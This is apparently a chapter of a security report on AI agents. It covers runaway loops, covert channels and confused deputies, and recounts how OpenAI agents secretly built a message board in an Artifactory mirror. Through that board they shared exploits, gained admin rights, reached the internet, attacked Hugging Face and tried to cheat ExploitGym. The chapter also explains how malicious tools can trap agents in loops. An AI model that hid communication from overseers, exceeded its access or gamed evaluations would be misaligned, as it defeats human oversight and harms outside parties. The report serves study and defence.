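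By the counting rule, a reply that the caller can predict carries zero bits, so repeating a call to get the same reply provides no new information. But an agent may no longer have the first reply. Many systems condense an agent's history when it gets too long, and *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that some models repeated calls mainly to fetch results that had been dropped this way. Others mostly re-checked results that they still had. Loops were more common on longer tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 22 percent of runs looped on tasks of one to three steps, compared with 70 percent on tasks of eleven or more. For models that repeat calls mainly to recover dropped results, better memory would probably prevent more repeats than a rule against repetition.

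### Runaway loops, by accident and by design

Repetition uses server time and also costs money, since AI companies charge by the *token*, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets, taken from public bug reports on 21 software projects for building agents. The largest loss, reported by one user, was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of a fault in how it condensed its history.

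The wider catalogue has 110 entries because Khan also included requests for spending limits and developers' admissions that such limits were missing. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries, though that number is approximate because the two people who sorted the entries agreed only moderately. Developers often fixed a reported fault within days, but Khan found no case in which anyone had caught the overrun before a user paid for it.

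The catalogue shows that these accidents recur, and Khan doesn't claim more than that. He searched for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop" in projects he had chosen partly because they had budget problems, so the 63 cases don't show how common overruns are.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that nothing was certain to stop. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, about 0.7 percent of those scanned. In one project, the program kept calling the model for as long as the model kept requesting web searches, with no limit on rounds or time. The true share is probably higher, because the scan cannot find agents that have a limit but make no progress before reaching it. However, a loop that could run indefinitely may never do so in practice.

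Agents can also create the problem while they work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents with email, chat and file access fell into long, wasteful conversations. They also readily started background programs with no stopping condition in response to harmless requests.

In all of these studies, runaway loops can arise unintentionally. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, produced similar behaviour on purpose by adding 14 malicious tools to the ordinary ones an agent could use through MCP. The tools' replies directed the agent to call another tool, and eventually to start again. No single call looked strange. With a coding agent and five models, token use rose by a factor of 5.5 to 142.4. In the worst case, a job that normally used about 46,000 tokens used 6.5 million.

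Answer quality did not reliably reveal the extra token use. On a set of hard science questions, most models were nearly as accurate as usual while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On programming and mathematics, several did much worse. A setting that cut short the model's reasoning at each step did not prevent the loops, because the extra tokens came from the number of calls.

The factor of 142 is an average over only seven programming problems, which Lee and colleagues selected because every model could solve them without the malicious tools. They left out harder problems because models sometimes entered long loops on those even without an attack. This selection isolates the effect of the tools, but it also lowers the baseline and so raises the ratio. Because such loops can occur on their own, an investigator who finds one on a difficult task cannot infer from the loop alone that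 somebody caused it. The text of the tools' replies would be better evidence. Even in a deliberate attack, the intent was that of whoever wrote the tools, and the agent was following what looked like instructions for its task.

### What vaguer replies would cost

Reducing every error message to "failed" can reduce leaks, but it also makes it harder for an honest agent to correct its mistakes. An agent told that line 40 refers to a missing file can fix that line, whereas one told only "failed" has to guess and send more requests. Whitehill notes that competition organisers provide scores for the same reason, to point entrants towards methods that work.

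Khan quotes a maintainer of smolagents, a framework for building agents, who also defended keeping detail. The maintainer decided against shortening the record of an agent's steps "because that would introduce silent errors".

Experiments in *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) give a rough idea of how much agents lose when information is removed, although they concern old tool replies in general and not error messages. Keeping all the old replies in full raised the average cost of a session by 21 to 36 percent. When the replies were deleted, agents finished only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When the replies were compressed, agents finished 10 with one AI provider and 11 with another. If error messages behave similarly, a well-chosen short message could keep most of the benefit, but Zhang and colleagues tested few tasks and picked ones that needed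 the history.

Some details in an error message help the agent without revealing hidden answers. A compiler error depends only on the agent's own program and the published rules of the language, so even a very long one reveals nothing about an answer key. The same is true of a message about a missing file in the agent's own sandbox. But a message like "Expected 4,096" from a hidden test reveals part of the key. An owner can therefore return compiler and missing-file errors in full and limit the detail in hidden-test results.

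Revealing a hidden test's expected value still creates a conflict. That value is often the most useful thing a programmer could see when fixing a bug, and an honest agent would use it for that purpose. But once the agent has seen it, you can't tell from a later "pass" whether the agent repaired the program or just made it return 4,096.

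## Can hidden channels through a shared service be closed?

An entrant who extracts answers from a leaderboard has to guess, and most guesses reveal little. A *covert channel*, a way of passing information through something not meant for communication, can carry much more because the sender and the receiver cooperate. Engineers can close many such channels, some of them easily. But programs that share a computer always have some way to affect one another, so the owner has to decide how much leakage to tolerate.

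### The customer, the service and the bill

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. He called the program the service and the person it belongs to the owner. For example, a firm might give its accounts to a tax program written by another company. A wrong tax return would give the firm evidence for a complaint, but the firm will usually see no sign of it if the program passes the accounts to its owner. The *confinement problem* is how to run such a program so that it can't transmit information to anyone except the customer.

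Access rules can stop the program from writing to the owner's files or sending the owner a message. The bill is harder to control because the owner has to receive a copy, and the program can encode a secret in the amount.

Suppose eight amounts, from $40.00 to $40.07, look equally plausible to the customer. Each can stand for one of the eight patterns of three bits, so a bill for $40.05 might mean 101. One bill carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and 100 bills carry 300 bits, enough for 300 yes-or-no facts about the customer. The customer overpays by at most seven cents per bill.

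The same counting rule limits what an oracle can reveal, but a cooperating sender can reach the limit by using all eight amounts equally often. Lampson estimated that even a bill in a restricted format could leak "a few bits or tens of bits".

His remedy was *masking*, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the service can only accept or reject the job, as with an ordinary purchase order. The bill then has only one possible amount, so the amount carries $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits of information.

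Masking works only if the customer can calculate the price. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) considers a customer who can tell only whether a bill is roughly plausible, because the billing routine is hidden inside a proprietary program. Bills for AI agents probably often have this problem, since they depend on how many tokens the model used, which the customer can't work out independently.

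### Two ways to use a cache

In a *storage channel*, one program changes something stored and another program later reads it, directly or indirectly. In a *timing channel*, one program affects how long something takes and another measures the delay.

A shared cache can leak information through both the content and the timing of its replies. A cache keeps copies of items that someone has already fetched, so it can answer later requests for them faster. Suppose two sandboxes use the same package mirror, and the first downloads a package that nobody else has requested. The mirror keeps a copy. If the second sandbox later requests that package and the reply is marked as coming from the cache, the second sandbox has learned one bit about the first. The owner could remove the mark, but the reply would still arrive sooner than usual, and the second sandbox could learn the same bit by timing it.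 Both requests are permitted, and both install a real package.

Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, keeps the names "storage channel" and "timing channel" but writes that the two do not differ fundamentally in theory. In practice, the distinction affects what an owner has to fix. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports tests of 17 AI providers for prompt caches, which save work when a request begins with text that the service has already processed. Response times revealed caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared at least one cache among all customers, so one customer could potentially learn about another's prompts. DeepSeek's replies included the number of tokens that came from its cache, but the researchers could not detect its caching from response times.

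The customers in those tests would have leaked information without meaning to, which makes the leak a *side channel*. The same cache becomes a covert channel if a customer uses it to send information on purpose.

Access rules can even create channels. Millen (1987) observed that covert channels exist under an "apparently airtight access control policy", and gave error messages that deny access as an example. In one of Gligor's cases, the operating system Unix won't delete a folder that isn't empty. A user who isn't allowed to look inside a secret folder can try to delete it and learn from the refusal that it contains something. A program with access to the folder can therefore send that user a bit by filling or emptying it.

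### How much a channel can carry

*Channel capacity* is the most information a channel can carry without error, in bits per use or per second. If the receiver always gets exactly what the sender sent, the counting rule gives the capacity per use, which is 3 bits for the eight amounts. If the program sends one bill a day, that is 3 bits a day.

Noise lowers the capacity. If other sandboxes sometimes download the obscure package too, a cached copy no longer proves that the first sandbox did. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the standard formula for one use of a channel:

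$$C = \max\,[H(X) - H(X \mid Y)].$$

*X* is the signal sent and *Y* is the signal received. $H(X)$ is the receiver's uncertainty about *X*, in bits, before receiving *Y*, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the amount of information that got through. The maximum is over all possible choices of how often the sender uses each signal. To get a capacity per second, we divide the difference by the average time per signal before taking the maximum.

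Noise alone doesn't close a channel. Lampson pointed out that as long as the sender has any effect on the system, a suitable code can get information through reliably, though the message takes longer when the effect is small.

An owner can also lower capacity by allowing fewer signals. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this idea to agents by putting a filter between the model and the programs it calls. If the filter passes seven different requests and turns everything else into a refusal, only eight outcomes are possible, so each request carries at most 3 bits. But this limit doesn't account for timing, and an agent that can choose when to send a request has more than eight options.

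### What it costs to remove a channel

The most direct way to close a cache channel is to give each user a separate cache. Web browsers provide good measurements of how much less effective this makes caching. Chrome 85 still kept one cache for all websites, according to Chrome's *Gaining security and privacy by partitioning the cache*. *Intent to Implement*, the Chromium developers' proposal to split the cache, warned that one site could detect whether another had loaded a given file. Chrome reported that after the split, the rate at which the browser failed to find a file in its cache rose by about 3.6 percent, and the share of data it loaded from the network rose by about 4 percent. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote that he had expected a larger effect.

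A package mirror might lose much more from separate caches, because sandboxes that run similar tasks need many of the same packages and so benefit more from sharing than unrelated websites do. If 200 sandboxes each need the same 50 packages, a shared cache fetches 50 packages from outside, whereas 200 separate caches fetch 10,000 in total.

Where the owner draws the boundary also matters. In the 2025 tests, Anthropic and OpenAI shared cached prompts for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini within an organization but not between organizations. This protects one company from another but doesn't separate two sandboxes that belong to the same company.

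Removing a channel can also make a system less reliable. Moskowitz and Kang describe a payroll program that asks a more secret program to calculate an employee's pay, waits for confirmation, and then resets the hours worked. The secret program could send information by choosing when to confirm. A filter that blocks the confirmation closes this channel, but the payroll program may then reset the hours even though its request never arrived. Changing the Unix rule about folders has a similar drawback, because existing programs may depend on the current rule.

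Gligor notes that programs sharing hardware (processors, memory or the connections between them) will have covert channels however the software is designed. An operating system can reduce the problem by running only programs with the same security level at the same time. But if all the waiting programs have different levels, every processor except one sits idle.

An owner also has to know about a channel before removing it. Lampson argued that a trustworthy operating system was possible, but doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel "in any system of even moderate complexity". Moskowitz and Kang concluded that nobody can completely eliminate covert channels from practical high-security systems.

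### What it costs to slow one down

Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity. The overhead of doing this varies a lot. Many operating systems numbered programs in the order they started, so a program could tell from a gap in the numbers that another had started something. Gligor estimates this channel's capacity at 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random makes the leak negligible and adds almost no overhead. Making the clocks that programs can read less precise reduced performance by 5 to 6 percent on one VAX computer.

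Other channels are more expensive to slow down. Moskowitz and Kang analysed a database in which an update succeeds only if every user agrees to it. Someone with access to secrets can send a 1 by refusing an update and a 0 by agreeing. The person who requested the update sees only whether it succeeded, so random refusals by the other users act as noise. The system could add refusals to disrupt the channel, but these would also block honest updates. With 15 users, their model gives these results:

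| Chance that each user refuses | Capacity per attempt | Average attempts for an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 bits | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 bits | 28 |

Going from 10 to 20 percent cuts the leak to a fifth but makes honest users wait nearly six times as long.

Moskowitz and Kang had a better way to time confirmations, which they called the pump. It stores each message in a buffer and confirms receipt after a random delay whose average follows the recipient's recent response times. The sender gets a confirmation but learns much less from its timing. They report no loss of performance when the sender and recipient work at about the same speed.

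### The limits of 1985

The US Defense Department put numbers on tolerable leakage in its 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers. The relevant section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, has three thresholds:

| Rate | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | "High", and inappropriate in a system described as secure |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | Administrators should be able to audit use of the channel where possible |

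The Department based the top figure on the speed of computer terminals at the time, reasoning that a computer is hardly secure if it can leak information as fast as an ordinary terminal displays it. It chose 1 bit per second as a compromise with performance, since slowing a channel often slows legitimate users too. Auditing was meant to let administrators detect and deal with significant leaks through channels that were impractical to remove.

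At one bit per second, a channel can carry 86,400 bits a day, or nearly 11 kilobytes. Gligor acknowledged that neither of the two lower figures followed from any specific policy, and argued that the right limit depends on what the system protects.

He compared two cases. In the first, a system holds 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2 million bits each and has a channel of 10,000 bits per second. In an hour, the channel can leak about 18 images, less than 0.2 percent of the collection, which he considered negligible. In the second, a system uses a 64-bit encryption key that stays valid for eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second is far more dangerous here, even though it is 100,000 times slower, because it can leak the whole key in under 11 minutes. He suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this case, so that the key would expire before all of it leaked.

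Moskowitz and Kang found a more basic problem with capacity. Because it is a long-run average, it can be zero even when a short message gets through. They imagined a channel that takes 1 unit of time to send its first bit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes $2^n - 1$ units, so the average rate falls towards zero and the capacity is zero. Yet a four-bit message arrives intact after 15 units. They proposed supplementing capacity with a *small message criterion*, which specifies how long a message the owner will tolerate leaking, in what time and with what accuracy.

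### Does a limit on bits limit the harm?

Schroeder de Witt argues that limits on leaked bits are even less reassuring when the sender and receiver can choose what to leak. Suppose an AI agent handles a loan applicant's 10,000-bit file, in which one bit records whether the applicant is likely to default, and the customer has limited the total leak to one bit. A program that leaks a bit at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking that one, while an agent that understands lending can pick it every time.

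A single bit is useless unless the receiver knows what it refers to. Two agents with similar knowledge may both assume, without discussing it, that the bit refers to the default prediction. Game theorists call an obvious choice that people converge on without communicating a *Schelling point*. The agents' shared knowledge then determines which question the bit answers, so the channel has to carry only the answer.

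The one-bit limit still holds in this example, but even a leak that small can do serious harm. Schroeder de Witt thinks this risk is especially high with AI agents, because nobody can fully specify a trained model's behaviour or reliably predict the conventions it has learned. Early experiments suggest that language models can signal covertly in simple ways and often settle on the same conventions independently.

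According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm if the owner can also establish any one of these conditions:

- The sender is not strategic, meaning that it doesn't choose what to leak for its effect.
- The parties don't share enough knowledge to single out the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available, which is roughly the number of bits needed to convey it.

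When each leaked bit does little harm, an ordinary limit on the channel's capacity is often enough. In Gligor's satellite image example, a sender could choose the most valuable images but could still leak only about 18 of them in an hour. Similarly, one leaked bit of the 812-bit answer key that Whitehill extracted from Kaggle would hardly have improved his score.

The capacity condition is very strict for a single damaging fact. If 5 percent of applicants are likely to default, whether a particular applicant is one of them has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. For a diagnosis that affects 1 person in 1,000, the entropy is about 0.01 bits. A capacity below the entropy may still be unsafe, because the receiver could guess much better than without the channel. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt says the channel must carry "almost no information" about the fact, which seems the better condition.

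A slow channel can still leak a secret if it runs long enough. At 0.1 bits per second, it carries 360 bits in an hour. A low rate therefore helps only if the job is short or the secret soon expires, as an encryption key might after eight hours. A medical diagnosis would still be sensitive after that time.

The condition about strategic senders is less new than the note suggests. Schroeder de Witt writes that an ordinary program has no reason to leak a credit score rather than an arbitrary part of the record. But a dishonest programmer could write it to leak exactly the credit score, and Lampson's problem already allowed for a dishonest owner. Schroeder de Witt also acknowledges earlier research that measured leaks by their value to an attacker. The new part is that an agent can choose which fact to leak after reading data that its developers never saw, so nobody has to pick the fact in advance.

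Copies of the same model are probably the worst case for shared knowledge, because whatever stands out to one is likely to stand out to another. A company that runs hundreds of copies of an agent therefore can't assume they will fail to coordinate.

Better AI also helps defenders, but Schroeder de Witt argues that it mostly improves monitoring and capacity reduction, which don't reliably limit harm. This seems too pessimistic, because a capable model could also help an owner identify the most damaging facts and withhold them from the agent. The agent can't leak a fact that it never receives and can't infer. But withholding a fact isn't an option when the agent needs it to do its job, for example to predict defaults.

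The note is a conceptual argument with no theorem or measurements of its own, so it doesn't show how often agents would leak information this way. Its practical importance also depends on whether agents have easier ways to pass information. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents' code, leaves side channels outside its threat model, which is reasonable while easier routes exist. A mirror that accepts uploads can pass whole files between sandboxes, and the agents that made a message board out of OpenAI's package service didn't have to limit their messages to a few bits.

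## How did AI agents turn a package service into a message board?

The agents at OpenAI could write plain text where other agents could read it, so they didn't need to hide bits in the timing of a cache. In May 2026, a few of them began leaving notes.

Two accounts describe what followed. OpenAI's technical report covers April to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses mainly on one week in July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on site at OpenAI.

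### What the service was for

The package service was Artifactory, the internal mirror mentioned earlier. It is made by the software company JFrog, and OpenAI ran it on its own systems. OpenAI expected it to make installation more reliable and to limit contact with the public internet. Artifactory was one of the few things outside the sandbox that an agent without internet access could reach.

OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential so that they could install packages. Installing a package only requires reading, and OpenAI's table of events calls it a "reader" credential, but agents could also use it to write files. Because they shared the credential, agents could read each other's files, and nobody could tell from the credential alone which agent had written a file.

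Agents could also discover that other agents were present. Wijk and colleagues explain that Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see which packages agents in other sandboxes had fetched.

### A stray file and a request for help

On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them without internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get Artifactory to fetch the outside material. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file to Artifactory.

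Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file it couldn't get. It reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It seems not to have expected much. In the reasoning that OpenAI published, the agent considers uploading a note and ends with "but likely no".

From May 13, other agents probing Artifactory began to find notes like this one. They came across the notes while browsing its file listings, then started writing their own, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The board grew without anyone planning it, because each agent only had to find a note and see that it could leave one too.

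It isn't clear when agents first wrote to the service. The narrative in OpenAI's report begins on May 8, but the table at the end gives April 20 as the date of the first known file written by agents. Both dates can be right, since the May 8 file isn't described as the first. In that case, agents had been able to write to Artifactory for at least 18 days before the events that OpenAI presents as the beginning.

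The sources also disagree about which agent wrote the first note. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agent that discovered it could write files then left a note about its discovery. OpenAI and Willison both say a different agent wrote the first note several days later. Their version has better support because OpenAI quotes the note and gives its date.

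Leaving the May 12 note required no software flaw, so it was a permitted interaction. It was also hidden work, because the credential was for installing packages. The May 8 agent had attempted a break-in, although it too needed no flaw to leave its file.

The board soon included information that agents could use for break-ins. By May 26, agents had relied partly on the notes to exploit a real flaw in Artifactory and reach the internet. According to Willison, OpenAI began training another experimental model on June 11, and that model could benefit from messages that earlier models had left.

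### The clean-up and the return

By July 4, agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's security staff investigated and found that agents had gained administrator rights through another flaw. The staff took the service offline on July 5 and had a rebuilt version running the next day. They withdrew the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make.

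The rebuilt service contained none of the old messages, which OpenAI describes as a side effect of the rebuild. The people leading the response did not yet know about the board, so they had not tried to prevent a new one.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. They could still leave something in the service that other agents could see, because even a user who is only allowed to install packages can change what a cache contains. In the earliest board that Wijk and colleagues found in these runs, agents requested pages with invented names, and the cache stored the names.

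About five hours later, an agent that was unaware of this board started the one that most agents came to use. It was working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. The agent had found that it could create folders in the package cache and had made several as tests. Over the next seven hours, it concluded that its assigned weakness could never reveal the flag. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the same service, and it realized that it could write a question as a folder's name. In its first message, it asked for ideas.

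The accounts differ on the time of this message too. OpenAI says the first write to the new board was at 16:01 UTC on July 8, while Wijk and colleagues put the first message at about 23:00. The test folders probably explain the difference, because about seven hours before the agent posted its question, it had learned that it could create folders.

| | Board of May to early July | Main board from July 8 |
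|---|---|---|
| Where agents wrote | Mostly in text files | In the names of folders |
| Access they used | The shared credential | The permissions for installing packages |
| Software flaw needed? | No | No |
| How OpenAI ended it | Rebuilt the service on July 6, for other reasons | Disabled 311 message-board repositories on July 20 |

Withdrawing the shared credential did not stop agents from creating the main board, because they no longer needed that credential. OpenAI says agents created the folders without logging in. Wijk and colleagues say creating them took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Both accounts can be true if agents could also install packages from the rebuilt service without logging in.

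The main board is somewhat harder to classify than the one in May. If JFrog treated the creation of folders without a login as a bug and fixed it, the board would have depended on a software flaw. But neither account calls this a bug, and as Wijk and colleagues understand it, Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating. On this evidence, the software worked as designed, and OpenAI's access rules were too permissive.

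### How large the board became

About 1,200 agents took part in the main board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. If that means 20,000 or more, at most 6 percent took part.

The board grew quickly at first. Three hours after the opening message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. When one agent found the board, it called the cache "a covert mailbox among agents" in its reasoning.

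A folder name can hold only a limited number of characters, so agents cut files into pieces and put each piece in a separate name. The copy of the board that Wijk and colleagues analysed has about 1.2 million entries, and about 1.05 million of them are pieces of 5,855 files, an average of 179 per file. The method was clumsy, but each name could carry far more than the 3 bits that the amount on Lampson's bill could convey. Agents generally wrote files in an alphabet of 64 characters, so a name with 200 of them carries 200 × $\log_2 64$ = 1,200 bits.

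During the week that Wijk and colleagues studied, about 37,400 messages shared information or ideas, and about 19,300 asked questions or made requests. As traffic increased, agents developed ways to organize it. On July 9, one agent created a folder to serve as its personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently because the main list had become too long, and others copied it. Agents also announced "holds" to stop others from changing something they were working on. Some agents respected the holds and others ignored them.

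Anyone could post under any name. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing messages cryptographically so readers could check whether two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

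The board also let work continue after an agent's run ended. The agent that started it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. While the newcomer was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

Most of this work aimed at getting a passing score without solving the task. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags, and they could have passed by submitting them, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how a flag was obtained. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check, so they spent days trying to get around this. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and that attack did exploit software flaws.

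### How reliable the count is

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Most were very long, often millions of tokens, so three people could not have read them in six days. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. They warn that these agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

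GPT-5.6 Sol had also used the message board. A search for agents that had used it returned 1,074 transcripts from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

This affects the message counts less than the figure of 700 attackers. The counts come mainly from searches for fixed text patterns, which anyone with the data could repeat. However, AI agents wrote most of the patterns and left tens of thousands of entries unclassified. The figure of 700 depends more on the judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to decide from each transcript whether an agent had joined in.

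There is better evidence that few participants are missing from the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent look for the author of each. It traced 93 messages to the exact actions that produced them, and six more to a likely or certain author. The transcripts therefore seem to include nearly every agent that posted, although they lack a little under a tenth of the activity on the board.

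The two accounts aren't fully independent. OpenAI supplied all the data, could remove non-public information, and drew on the outside investigation for its own report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their investigation didn't cover the events of May, so the history of the earlier board comes only from OpenAI.

### Which agents took part

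The agents that used the board were mostly stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Yet according to OpenAI, these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. We can compare how often the two groups of tasks came up, relative to their size:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

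A task that nobody has solved isn't necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. That is well above the 22 percent that nobody has solved, so either the estimate is too high or models had sometimes obtained the right flag by another route. The cases from May are similar, since one agent lacked its Google Drive files and the other lacked its protein database.

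Participation also rose with reasoning effort, which is roughly how much a model may write while working on a problem. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products allow.

The effects of difficulty and effort are hard to separate. An agent that solves its task submits an answer and stops. An agent with an impossible task may keep going until its budget runs out, which gives it more time to come across the board. This probably affects the result for effort less, because OpenAI, not the agents, chose the effort levels. But even an agent whose inclinations never changed would be more likely to find the board in a longer run. The data show which conditions went with participation more clearly than they show whether long reasoning makes a model more willing to use a channel it has already found.

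### Did training reward it?

OpenAI trains its leading models to work in groups. A model can start a few helper agents and exchange messages with them through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool found other ways to communicate.

This often began when an agent wrote a note into a shared system to aid its own memory or to test what the system would accept, not to reach anyone. When another agent found the note, it sometimes concluded that other agents were present and that it could use the same system to work with them. OpenAI believes the behaviour arose because the models generalized from their training with the collaboration tool.

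Training could then have strengthened the habit. Reinforcement learning makes the actions in a high-scoring run more likely in later runs. If an agent gets a missing file by leaving a note and then passes its task, training strengthens the note-writing along with everything else the agent did, even if nobody intended to reward communication.

To test this account, OpenAI used AI monitors to search the agents' recorded reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with another agent, rose sharply.

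The constant overall rate is evidence against the simplest version of OpenAI's account, in which training made agents more inclined to communicate in general. The rise in data sharing fits a narrower version, in which training mainly strengthened useful exchanges because, unlike idle notes, they can raise a score.

But the rise could also have come from growth in the board itself. OpenAI says the agents of July 8 had been trained while the earlier board was in use. If the board was growing during the run OpenAI analysed, agents late in training would have found more notes than agents early in training, and might have shared more data without having become more inclined to share. Testing early and late versions of the model in a service with no notes would be one way to separate the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report such a test.

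In July, agents from the late version of the model met an empty service and built a new board within about a day, so they didn't need old notes to prompt them. But there was no early version to compare them with. The agent that started the main board took seven hours to get from its test folders to its first message, which looks more like working the idea out than falling back on a trained habit. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the board, so the willingness to use it wasn't limited to one experimental model.

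OpenAI says that reinforcement "likely" made the idea of using Artifactory as a message board more evident to the agents. Wijk and colleagues could not check this, because the causes in training were outside their scope. Training plausibly contributed, but the published evidence doesn't show how much.

### When communication is a problem

OpenAI writes that communication between agents is "not problematic behavior on its own". It objects that, in the July case, agents with different tasks found their own way to collaborate outside the tool OpenAI had provided, with unpredictable results.

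The note of May 12 supports this view. In it, the agent asked whether anyone had a file it needed, which according to Willison was missing by accident. A human employee would be expected to do the same. If OpenAI had seen the note at the time, it could have supplied the file and the task would have gone ahead as intended.

The same message would do more damage in an evaluation. In July, some agents with identical tasks formed teams, and a few of these teams looked for the intended solution instead of a way to cheat. Even that help would have spoiled the measurement. At least one agent reasoned, in a paraphrase by Wijk and colleagues, that the board was risky because the task didn't tell agents to help each other.

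The official tool also limits who talks to whom, connecting a small number of helpers that all work on the same task. On the board, an agent could take instructions from hundreds of others working on unrelated tasks. An owner who wants agents to communicate therefore has to decide which ones may talk to each other.

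## Can a service that fetches or displays web pages end up working for an agent?

Agents at OpenAI used Artifactory, a package service, to talk to each other, and some also used it to reach systems outside their sandboxes. OpenAI had given Artifactory internet access but had withheld it from many of the agents. Those agents could still reach the internet if they could make Artifactory send requests they chose. Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*, because someone gets it to use permissions that they lack themselves.

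### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler could write debugging output to a file that the customer named. The company also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so it had the compiler record statistics in a file in the compiler's own folder. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that folder.

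The same folder held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The customer wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system opened it and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

It is hard to say which piece of software was wrong. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct while the compiler had only its customers' permissions, and became wrong when Tymshare added the folder permission for an unrelated purpose. To notice the danger, someone would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file.

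Checking file names doesn't solve the problem. If the compiler blocked writes to every file in its folder, it would also block people with a legitimate reason to write there. If it blocked only the billing file, other sensitive files would remain exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its customer and its own folder permission. When the compiler opened a file, it had no way to tell the operating system which of the two to use.

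Tymshare first added a command that let a program switch between the two authorities. But some programs soon needed more than two, and some permissions had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred to use a *capability*, a reference that identifies a thing and permits its holder to use it, like a car key. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer who can't write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give, and couldn't get the compiler to write to it just by naming it.

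Hardy reports that systems built this way were usually smaller than equivalent conventional ones and performed very well. He wasn't a neutral judge, because he was senior architect at the company that made one of them, but his diagnosis of the compiler doesn't depend on these claims.

### What a caller gains from a fetching service

A web address can play the same part as the name of the billing file. Many services accept an address from a caller and visit it themselves, for example to preview a link, save a page as a PDF or download a package. The website receives the request from the service, not the caller, and responds on that basis.

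The caller can use the service's position in the network, meaning the machines the service can reach and the ones that trust it. Often the caller can also use some of the service's processor time, because most modern pages contain scripts, small programs that a browser has to run before it can display the page properly. A service that turns spreadsheets into PDFs may have no network access, but it still has to calculate the formulas.

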